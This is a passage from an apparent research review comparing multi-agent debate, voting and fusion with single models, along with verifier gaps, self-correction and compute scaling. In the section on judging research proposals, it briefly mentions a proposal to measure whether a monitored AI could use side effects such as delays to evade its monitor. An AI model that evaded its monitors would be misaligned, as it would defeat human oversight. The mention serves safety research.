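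Averaged over these 14 combinations, a single run scored 67.0%, the five-way vote 74.7% and a two-round debate 71.5%. The extra samples added 7.7 points, and the discussion then lost 3.2. A study that compared debate only with a single run would credit debate with a gain of 4.5 points.

The results varied widely around the average. Debate was ahead of the vote in six combinations, level in one and behind in seven, and in the typical combination it trailed by less than a point. Much of the average loss comes from Qwen on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. A third round lowered debate's score to 67%. But Du and colleagues, testing ChatGPT in 2023, found debate's largest advantage over voting on arithmetic, so whether debate helps with a type of problem seems to depend on the model.

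*PACE* looked for the same pattern in nine published studies, which together tested 516 pipelines. Five of the studies had enough data to compare pipelines with both a single pass and several samples from a single model. The pipelines beat the single pass in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared against the samples. Only 15 of those 53 leads had been larger than the noise to begin with, so many of the reported wins were unreliable even against the single pass. The other 70 leads remained, but often the samples had used less computation than the pipeline, or the study didn't report how much they had used.

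Some of the nine studies gave both sides the same limit on thinking tokens, steps or number of answers. The pipeline was ahead in 44 of the 156 comparisons with equal limits, and 16 of those 44 came from Tran and Kiela's tests at 100 tokens.

These counts do not show how often pipelines help in general. The audit did not search the literature systematically, six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 pipelines. In that study, the AgentVerse system scored between 5% and 25% on six tests where the same model alone scored between 40% and 86%. The small model seems to have been unable to operate the pipeline, so these scores are weak evidence about collaboration. Another study used the best score from several runs as its single-model baseline, which favours the single model. The audit does show that comparing a pipeline with a single pass does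 not reliably reveal whether the models' exchange had any effect.

### How discussion can lower accuracy

Discussion can make a group worse by making its members' attempts more alike. A vote works because separate attempts make partly different mistakes.

Choi and colleagues describe this with a simple mathematical model. Each agent keeps a tally of the possible answers and picks its own answer at random in proportion to the tally. After each round, it adds the answers it has heard. Suppose the right answer starts with 60% of every agent's tally. On average, 60% of the answers an agent hears will be right, so the expected share stays at 60% however long the debate lasts. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more similar as they influence one another. Five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68%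 of the time. If they all come to agree, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

The agents in this model count answers without judging the reasons for them, and judging reasons is what debate is supposed to contribute. If correct reasoning is more persuasive than incorrect reasoning, the expected share of right answers should rise. Choi and colleagues found that debate improved when they changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence.

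*PACE* allows for persuasion in both directions and derives a point at which debate begins to lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability u, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability v. If a share p of the agents are right, one round changes that share by

(1 − p)u − pv

which is negative whenever p is greater than u/(u + v). Say that u is 0.3 and v is 0.1, so that agents are three times as likely to correct a mistake as to abandon a right answer. The threshold is then 0.75. If 60% of the agents are right at first, one round raises that to 66%. If 90% are right, it lowers it to 84%, because there are few mistakes left to correct and many right answers to lose. A reliable outside check that blocks bad changes would lower v and move the threshold towards 1.

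Even below the threshold, debate may not be worth it. In the example, debate raises each agent's accuracy from 60% to 66%, but a majority vote among five agents that answered without debating would be right 68% of the time. A vote after the debate might do better than 66%, depending on how similar the answers have become.

The threshold is useful for thinking about the problem, but there is no good evidence that real systems have a fixed one. The formula assumes that u and v stay the same however many of the other agents are right, which is unlikely. Agents that ignored one another and answered again would also switch in both directions, so switching alone doesn't prove influence. *PACE* searched the earlier studies' results for a break at some level of accuracy and didn't find one.

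The evidence for conformity itself is better. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, all five copies ended the debate on the same wrong answer in 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A placebo debate on the same questions scored 55.0%, against 56.7% for the real debate, a difference well within the noise for 250 questions. Most of the gain from debate over a single pass apparently had little to do with the content of the messages.

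### A case where exchange beat voting

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, controlled for computation and reached a different conclusion. They ran many versions of voting, debate and fusion on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version of the model in PACE's experiment. They estimated how long each version would take on a standard chip, including the time to move the model's weights out of memory.

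A single pass scored 64.3%. At similar cost to one another, the best voting pipeline scored 68.7%, the best debate pipeline 70.0% (1.3 points above voting) and the best fusion pipeline 71.4% (2.7 points above voting). Every call in these pipelines went to the same model, so differences in knowledge between models can't explain the gains.

Voting reached its best score with ten samples and did no better with about twenty. Fusion kept improving up to five copies and four layers, though a fifth layer brought no further gain. Fusion could plausibly benefit more from extra computation because an aggregator can choose an answer that a vote would reject. If the pattern holds up, the sceptics are right that fusion needs extra computation, but wrong that voting would have improved as much with the same computation.

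A gap of 2.7 points is weak evidence, however. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, although the gap itself is probably more certain because every method answered the same questions. Picking the best version of each method can also inflate its score. *PACE* simulated a choice among 20 pipelines that were no better than the baseline, using 100 questions, and the winner looked about seven points better than it was. With 1,000 questions, the same effect would be about two points. Voting has only one setting to vary, the number of samples, so it had fewer chances of a lucky score. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a much smaller fusion with three copies and two layers scored 70.1%, and Wunderlich and colleagues found similar patterns on a second test.

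The same experiments are discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace a large model with small ones. No pipeline built from Llama 3.1 8B reached 53%, even when it used more computation than a single pass of the 70B model, which scored 64.3%. Mixing the two sizes showed that the quality came from the proposals. Fusion scored 69.6% when the large model wrote the proposals and the small one combined them. With the roles reversed, it scored 52.9%, more than 11 points below the large model alone, apparently because reading poor answers made the large model worse.

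### Why the studies disagree

Some of the papers only seem to disagree, because early ones compared pipelines with a single pass and later ones compared them with a vote. But that can't explain why fusion beat voting in one experiment and lost to it in another. In *PACE*'s experiment, which also used MMLU-Pro, fusion scored 50.8%, about seven points below a vote with the same number of tokens, and that gap is larger than the noise.

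The way the researchers counted computation explains some of this. PACE's experiment counts every token a pipeline's models read at full weight. An estimate of running time would give those tokens much less weight, because a chip can process a prompt's tokens together but must write an answer one token at a time. Counting only written tokens moved debate from 1.5 points behind voting to 0.2 points ahead, but fusion still trailed voting by 4.8 points, down from 7.2.

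The design of the pipeline probably matters too. Wunderlich and colleagues tried many designs and found that debate did best with two rounds, and that extra rounds often didn't help or made results worse. PACE's experiment fixed one design in advance, with five copies and three rounds. This avoids selecting a design that did well by luck, but a poor choice can make the whole method look bad. A developer with a particular task would try several designs, and ought to count the computation used to try them.

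Model size is another obvious difference. A 70B model should be better than an 8B one at telling good answers from bad, and fusion depends on that. But some of Wunderlich and colleagues' fusion pipelines were among the most efficient options for the 8B model as well, so size can't be the whole explanation. The two teams also used different prompts and different ways of extracting the final answer, and Wunderlich and colleagues ran the 8B model in compressed form. The simplest way to find the cause would be to run both designs with the same model and the same accounting, but nobody has done this yet.

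None of these experiments provides much evidence about the best current models. Wunderlich and colleagues used no reasoning models, and the main experiment in PACE used one small model that can't reason at length before answering. Tran and Kiela did use reasoning models, but tested them on questions that require linking several facts, with no tools and no long task to divide among agents.

### A test on economics papers

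All of these tests have short answers that a program or a judge can mark, and voting is available as an alternative. Feedback on a research paper has no short answers to count votes on, and one might expect several critics to notice more than a single critic would. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, tested this with 44 meta-analyses in economics, which combine the results of many earlier studies. They built two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected them to win. They registered their plan for the experiment in advance so that they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the result.

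Each paper's authors ranked three reports on it by how useful they would be for improving the paper. One report came from a single pass of a leading model, and the other two came from the debate tools mad-research and paper-workshop. All the reports had the same length and layout, and the authors didn't know which was which. On average, they ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research and 0.57 above paper-workshop, out of a largest possible difference of two places. Neither margin of error includes zero, though the true difference from paper-workshop could be as small as 0.16.

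Paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens as the single pass. The extra computation didn't help at all here, so the result goes further than the claim that pipelines gain only from extra computation. Holding all the reports to the same length may have hurt the debate tools, because anything more they found had to fit into the same space. The authors judged how useful the reports were, not whether the criticisms were correct. Both debate tools came from one team, so a better design might do better. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it ahead of all three AI reports.

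## The view that combination multiplies what scale provides

Combining models may help more when the models are good. A critic can only report the faults it can detect. If a small model treats 2(x − 35) as the right count of emeralds in the chest problem, it will approve a solution containing that mistake, and using three copies won't change that. A more capable model would catch the extra 35. Economists call two goods complements when more of one makes the other more useful, as with printers and ink. On this view, scale and combination are complements, so a developer can't keep replacing one with the other.

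The results so far are mixed, and whether bigger models benefit more depends on how one measures the benefit. Voting raised PaLM's score on school maths much more than it raised the smaller UL2's. But when Li, Zhang and colleagues asked each question 40 times, the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 gained 24 points and the 70-billion-weight version gained 20. The larger version still recovered a greater share of the points it had been missing, 20 of 46 (43%) compared with 24 of 65 (37%) for the smaller one.

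### The generation-verification gap

Suppose that a generator answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and that a verifier passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 40 are right, and the verifier passes 32 of those. It also passes 18 of the 60 wrong ones. That leaves 50 answers, of which 32, or 64%, are right. Filtering has raised accuracy by 24 points, and this is the generation-verification gap. For a generator f and a verifier g, where J is average accuracy,

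gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement. Here the generator was wrong 60% of the time, so the relative gap is 24/60, or 0.40. When a model checks its own answers, the gap measures how much it could gain from doing so.

This is what the same verifier would do for generators of different quality:

| Generator's accuracy | After filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
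|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.9% | 12.9 points | 0.14 |
| 40% | 64.0% | 24.0 points | 0.40 |
| 70% | 86.2% | 16.2 points | 0.54 |
| 90% | 96.0% | 6.0 points | 0.60 |

The gap in points rises and then falls, because a generator that is usually right leaves few errors to fix. The relative gap keeps rising, although the verifier is no better in the last row than in the first. A relative gap that grows with model size therefore does not by itself show that bigger models are better critics.

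The example also assumes that the generator has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly. If it instead always succeeds on 40% of the questions and always fails on the rest, filtering adds nothing, because its answers to any given question are all right or all wrong.

### Experiments on three model families

Both measures come from *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. All were base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. Each model answered every question 128 times and then checked each answer once. In one method, the model labelled the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its probability for "Correct" served as the score. In another, it wrote a short justification before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten. *Mind the Gap* also used knockout tournaments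 in which the model compared answers in pairs.

These are some of the results on GSM8K, the school maths problems, when the models wrote a justification and the researchers kept answers with at least eight marks out of ten:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.6% | 0.3 points | 0.004 |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.6% | 1.0 points | 0.018 |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.4% | 3.4 points | 0.122 |
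| Qwen 2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 0.016 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 0.100 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 0.137 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 0.143 |

(Song and colleagues work out the relative gap for each question and then average, so it doesn't follow directly from the other two columns.)

The smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, and the relative gap rose with training compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap. Higher accuracy alone would produce some of this rise, but if larger models were no better at verifying, the relative gap should grow roughly no faster than accuracy. Llama 2 70B was four times as accurate as the 7B version, and its relative gap was about thirty times as large, so it does seem to be a better critic. The evidence is weaker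 for Qwen 2, because the relative gap grew less than accuracy did between the 1.5B and 72B versions, although the bigger model's mistakes were probably harder to find.

Bigger models did not gain more points from checking. Qwen 2 1.5B gained more than Qwen 2 72B. "Multiplies" therefore fairly describes only the share of errors that checking removes. The gains were also small, with no single method adding more than eight points for any model on these problems.

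The pattern has exceptions. Qwen 1.5 7B had a smaller relative gap than the 4B version under the same marking. With "Correct" or "Incorrect" labels, Qwen 2 0.5B gained 4.6 points at one cut-off and lost 6.6 at another, so the claim that small models can't improve this way at all is too strong. When the researchers repeated some tests on models with post-training, the trend appeared in Llama 2's chat models but not in Qwen's. Almost everyone who uses a language model uses one with post-training, so this seriously limits the finding.

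The most striking support for this view came from sudoku. Although a person can easily check a completed four-by-four grid, filtering didn't help every model. Qwen 2 7B solved 2% of the puzzles and gained nothing from filtering, while Qwen 2 72B solved 9% and gained 17 points. But size alone wasn't enough, because Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B both did slightly worse after filtering. Song and colleagues suspect that models had seen plenty of checked maths during pre-training but very little checked sudoku.

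They also let one model check another's answers, in the Llama 2 and Qwen 2 families. The gap grew with better verifiers and shrank with better generators, presumably because better generators make mistakes that are harder to spot. Having a small model check a large one didn't always help. The gap is therefore largest when a strong model checks a weak one, but that is rarely the best arrangement, because the weak model's initial score is so low. In Wunderlich and colleagues' fusion experiments, for instance, the large model was more useful for writing proposals than for combining those written by the small model.

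If checking helps once, a developer might train the model on the answers it passed and repeat the process. Song and colleagues tried this with Qwen 1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and within four on a harder set of maths problems, and it shrank about as quickly for large models as for small ones. The models' answers had become more consistent, but on some questions they had converged on wrong answers that also passed the models' own checks. This narrowing disappeared when the researchers filtered with the true answers, but remained when they used the more capable Qwen 1.5 72B to check the 7B model's work.

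### Facts, and critics from another family

In these experiments, filtering failed most clearly on factual questions. Song and colleagues expected this because checking an answer can't give a model a fact it hasn't learned, such as who wrote a novel. Qwen 2 72B correctly answered 41% of the trivia questions in Natural Questions, filtering changed that score by less than half a point, and no model gained as much as one point.

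Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a large gap between newer models' ability to recognise facts and their ability to produce them. They first trained small open models on invented facts, such as that a remedy called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and with enough exposure most of them could do both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores. When asked for the final score of a game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When given a possible score to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

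If GPT 5.4 could screen its own answers that well, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. It almost certainly can't, because the wrong scores in this test came from the researchers, whereas a model's own wrong answers are ones it already rates as plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not test filtering, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier one. Their result does suggest a use for different models in one team, because a model that can't recall a fact may still recognise it when another model supplies it.

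A smaller model distilled from a large one may make a poor critic. Davidson and colleagues found that distilled versions of these models had wider gaps, because they had lost more of the ability to produce facts than to check them. But the distilled models mainly kept the tendency to accept right statements and lost more of the ability to reject wrong ones, so as critics they approve too much.

A critic from another model family might notice mistakes that a copy of the generator would miss. On stock prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were each more than 90% accurate, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance. Even so, if each model is wrong 8% of the time and their errors coincide at twice the chance rate, Gemini would also be wrong on about 16% of GPT's mistakes and might correct the other 84%.

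The best result for such critics comes from a 2026 test of ten research problems in mathematics. Nature reported that a system from ETH Zurich did best, solving six. According to Scientific American, the system was built around the same ChatGPT model that OpenAI entered in the test, but it could consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. Groups from UCLA and Princeton also built systems in which chatbots check one another, but these solved fewer problems. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid says such systems help by making the AI keep working on the problem. A council of ChatGPT copies might have had the same effect, and ten problems are too few to tell whether the persistence or the mix of models made the difference. Some runs cost almost $1,000 and ended in a wrong answer.

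### Self-correction without an outside check

Filtering needs several answers to choose from, while self-correction needs only one, which the model checks for faults and rewrites. Early results looked good, but *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes how quickly self-correction ran into limits. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and revises its own text, stopped improving after a few rounds. Also in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers often got worse when they tried.

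As in a debate, a model that is usually right can lose more by changing its answers than it gains. If it is right 80% of the time, corrects 20% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, it ends at 76%. If a program first identifies the wrong answers, the model revises only those and ends at 84%. Self-correction could fail in this way during the same period in which Song and colleagues found positive gaps, because their models only had to prefer right answers slightly more often than wrong ones and never had to write a better answer.

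Reasoning models changed this in part. Developers trained them by reinforcement learning, largely on problems with checkable answers, and this training rewarded going back over a doubtful step whenever that led to the right result. These models can now catch some of their own mistakes without an outside check during use, but they learned to do so with the help of outside checks in training. The habit should help most on problems that resemble the training problems. On factual questions, Davidson and colleagues report that giving GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 more room to reason made no meaningful difference to how often they produced or verified facts correctly, and that it made OpenAI's models more willing to accept both true and false statements.

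Zhang and colleagues doubt that size is what current models lack. They borrow the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. In their version, a model must be able to describe and simulate its own workings before it can keep improving itself. If so, a bigger model would not necessarily be a better judge of itself. But they cannot measure how close a model is to this threshold, and the sudoku results at least look as if some larger models had passed a threshold.

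### Judging research proposals

Maths answers and basketball scores can be checked against the truth, but in much of the work where people would like a critic, nobody can check the result quickly, and a few experts' opinions are the best standard available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests models on work of this kind. A model reads two AI safety research proposals and has to say which one experienced researchers preferred. One proposal would measure whether a monitored AI system could use side effects such as delays to work out how to evade its monitor.

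Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing usually gives between 40% and 60% agreement, so Fable 5 was barely better than guessing, and no other model was clearly better than guessing.

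This is a problem for the idea that critics improve with scale. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are far more capable than the models in Song and colleagues' experiments, yet they couldn't reliably tell which proposal the researchers preferred.

The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which would leave it right on only about four of the other 18. On those 18 pairs, hiding the question raised the models' scores by 17 points. Better instructions might therefore correct some of these mistakes without a bigger model.

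With more reasoning, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60%. Of the five models that Baig and colleagues tested this way, it was the only one that improved both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. This fits the view that extra computation helps better models more, although the improvement is about eleven pairs.

The test may also be harder than everyday criticism. Opus 4.6 had already screened the proposals in several rounds, which probably removed many of the faults that a model can recognise. Similarly, in Song and colleagues' tournaments, each further round of comparison generally added less. And the labels measure agreement with a small group of researchers, who may be wrong about which project would turn out better.

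On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not, and wondered whether the models mainly lacked debate. A co-author agreed that it would be fairer to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked, and also argued that a reasoning model should make better use of extra computation than a staged discussion would.

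The human data don't give debate much support either. After discussion, agreement with researchers outside it rose from 59% to 68% among strongly confident judgements, but fell from 53% to 49% over all judgements. Discussion seems to have helped mainly by showing which judgements deserved confidence. It can also catch simple mistakes, and in 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal.

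### Small critics with special training

People who think combination can replace scale have a good reply to much of this: a critic doesn't have to be good at everything. The worked example described the verifier by only two rates, the 80% of right answers and the 30% of wrong answers it passed. A small model trained for one task could have better rates on that task than a much larger general model. A few lines of code would check sudoku answers better than every model Song and colleagues tested. They attribute the sudoku results to too little practice at checking, and a developer can supply more practice without making the model bigger.

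As early as 2021, Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results on school maths from a generator and a verifier of 6 billion weights each than from a single answer by a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, trained on the same problems. The verifier chose among the generator's solutions. DeepSeek has since trained a verifier for whole proofs as part of DeepSeekMath-V2, although that model is not small.

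Cobbe and colleagues could label as many solutions as they liked by comparing final answers with an answer key, but research proposals have no such key. Going by the schedule that Baig and colleagues describe, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time and produced 92 usable pairs, far fewer than one would normally want for training a critic. When they showed the models examples of the researchers' preferences, some models improved and others didn't, and the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The author who replied on LessWrong also doubts that training on one test of this kind would carry over well to others, because models would probably be much stronger already if it did.

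## How much training extra computation at use can replace

Training a small critic for one task costs far less than training a bigger model. How much developers need such alternatives depends on how much models still improve with size, and on how much inference compute it takes to get the same improvement without making the model bigger.

### What ten times more training compute buys

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that one of the published formulas fitted the data badly, because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

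L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.817, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a limited number of weights and limited training data.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With ten times the compute, a developer can therefore train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

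| Training compute | Weights | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the avoidable loss, so successive increases lower the loss by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023. The first raises the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%. A small average gain can still include a large gain on the few tokens that matter. In the chest problem, for example, getting the right answer depends almost entirely on whether the model writes 2x or 2(x − 35).

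The table shows the shape of the curve more reliably than the exact numbers. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula extrapolates poorly from smaller training runs to larger ones, and that the errors grow with the gap in compute. The 1.817 also has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the gain between the last two rows.

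### Whether scaling has slowed

People who say scaling is slowing can mean that each unit of compute improves models less than before, that little unused training text is left, that spending is growing more slowly, or that models' abilities are improving more slowly.

Each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the previous unit did, but this was already true when the formula appeared in 2022. Developers have kept progress going by multiplying their compute rather than adding a fixed amount each year.

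Running out of data would be more serious. If developers had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and used all their extra compute on larger models, then by the formula even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.892, worse than the 100× model in the table. So far, developers have found more data. Elon Musk, for instance, plans to train the next Grok model on everything that SpaceX has recorded in 25 years. Globaia reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw no clear bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms over the following 12 months. METR had changed its view of those bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

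Spending is still growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, an online dashboard, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

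Growth in the supply of chips has slowed, though. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. If the compute used in training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of this supply has to double every year, which can't last. Developers have also been training for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this. It expects longer runs to stop making economic sense around 2027. Growth in training compute therefore seems likely to slow within a few years.

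The debate about abilities began in late 2024, when the press reported that the next large models were improving less than their developers had hoped. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this in February 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found it disappointing, and an analyst at Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Each GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5 broke that pattern in August 2025.

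GPT-4.5 seemed disappointing mostly because of when it was released. Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, GPT-4o 128.8 in May 2024 and GPT-4.5 137.6. Models without reasoning were therefore improving faster during the supposed slowdown than before it. But OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model that scored 142.7, so GPT-4.5, a very large model that answered without reasoning, looked like a step back.

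Progress in abilities has not slowed since then. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch AI also finds that METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

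It is harder to say how much of this comes from size, because the leading American developers rarely publish the size of their models. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, while its predecessors had about one trillion. It scored 157.3 on the index in July 2026, six points more than Kimi K2.6 scored three months earlier. But The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* reports that Moonshot had also made training about 2.5 times as efficient. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers whether some of the rapid gains of early 2026 came from an unusually large jump in training compute that developers can't repeat.

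Size alone doesn't guarantee that a model will be strong, or that it will be finished. Musk announced in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have six trillion weights, and in April 2026 that models with six and ten trillion were in training. According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Grok 5 had not come out by early December 2026, and Musk had conceded that the current Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5.

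Developers have reason to want a substitute for scale even though progress has not stopped. The best argument for one is that reasoning models have already shown how much a model can gain from extra computation at use, combined with training in how to use it. On three tests of maths and science, a model without reasoning would have needed about ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale.

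### The exchange rate

In 2021, Andy Jones estimated for board games how many times more inference compute a model needs to match one trained with ten times more compute. Villalobos and Atkinson, at Epoch AI, made the same kind of estimate in 2023 for several techniques and kinds of model. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* summarizes their findings as showing that ten times more inference compute is often worth three to ten times more training compute. At that rate, a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of ten needs 10 to 100 times more inference compute to make up for it.

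Villalobos and Atkinson offered their figures only as a rule of thumb, because the rate varied so much between techniques and tasks. The trade also works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, according to Epoch AI. Beyond that, more thinking or more attempts add very little. In the 2024 result mentioned earlier, Snell and colleagues found that a small model outperformed one 14 times larger on problems that the small model could already sometimes solve.

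The newest estimate, for reasoning models, comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by training compute and by the number of tokens used. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 operations scored 70% using 111,300 tokens. The best models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of 14.

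Using 14 times as many tokens takes less than 14 times as much computation, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. If the developers had divided their compute between size and data as the Chinchilla formula recommends, the model with a tenth of the training compute would be 3.2 times smaller. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation. On this estimate, replacing training takes much less extra computation at use than the older rule of thumb suggests.

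That may be too optimistic. Nobody trained these models for comparison, so they also differ in age and training methods. Some of the small models may also have learned from the outputs of much larger ones, in which case their own training accounts for only part of the computation needed to produce them.

The same data show that inference compute can't replace training indefinitely. Scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every half-year of releases, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. On most tests, however, newer models can use more tokens than older ones before their scores level off.

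OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison, because they came out on the same day and each has three levels of reasoning effort. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of tool use, the smaller model gained more per token.

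The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests. If it gains more from every extra token, the smaller model falls further behind as both use more tokens. This result is evidence against the conclusion Ruiloba Portilla draws from it, that inference compute replaces training compute best on hard, long tasks.

For some pipelines, extra computation at use cannot replace training. Wunderlich and colleagues' small-model pipelines, for example, never matched a single pass of the larger model, even with more computation.

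### Problems that a model almost never solves

The exchange rate gets worse on hard problems for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and that an outside check recognises a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For an even chance of success, the model needs about 0.7/p attempts when p is small:

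| Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 |

If more training would raise a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 10% to 20%, the model without that training can make up for it with about twice as many attempts, but if the training would raise the chance from 0.01% to 1%, it needs a hundred times as many. Training often produces gains as large as the second on hard problems, when the model learns a method it would otherwise find only by luck.

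This also helps explain why scores level off. Most tests mix easy and hard questions, and the first few attempts solve the questions with a high p. The remaining questions have a low p, so each further point takes more attempts than the last. If a question depends on a fact the model never learned, p may be close to zero.

Without an outside check, rare right answers are even harder to pick out. A vote will almost never choose an answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts. The example verifier from earlier, which passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, doesn't help much either. If 10% of the answers are right, 23% of those it passes are right, but if only 0.01% are right, that share is 0.027%, or about 3,700 wrong answers for every right one.

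### One agent or many at a fixed budget

A developer can add computation at use by giving one agent more tokens or by running more agents. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when each is better for the same total budget. They call the first option "scaling up" and the second "scaling out", but neither changes the model's training.

Liu and colleagues' main theory covers yes-or-no questions. An agent's edge is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, so an agent that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.2. They assume that while the edge is small, it grows in proportion to x^β, where x is the number of tokens the agent uses. If β is 0.2, using ten times as many tokens multiplies the edge by about 1.6.

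Scaling out uses a tree of votes. The agents vote in groups of b, each group passes its majority answer up to a group in the next layer, and this continues until one answer remains. With unlimited capacity to read messages, one central aggregator would do at least as well, but a real model can read only so much at once. While the edge is small, each layer multiplies it by

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)f)

Here f is the gain from a vote among independent agents (1.875 for groups of five), ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, and γ is the reliability of their messages, from 0 for noise to 1 for perfect transmission. Each extra layer also multiplies the number of agents by b. The edge therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power

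s = log α / log b

This gives three cases:

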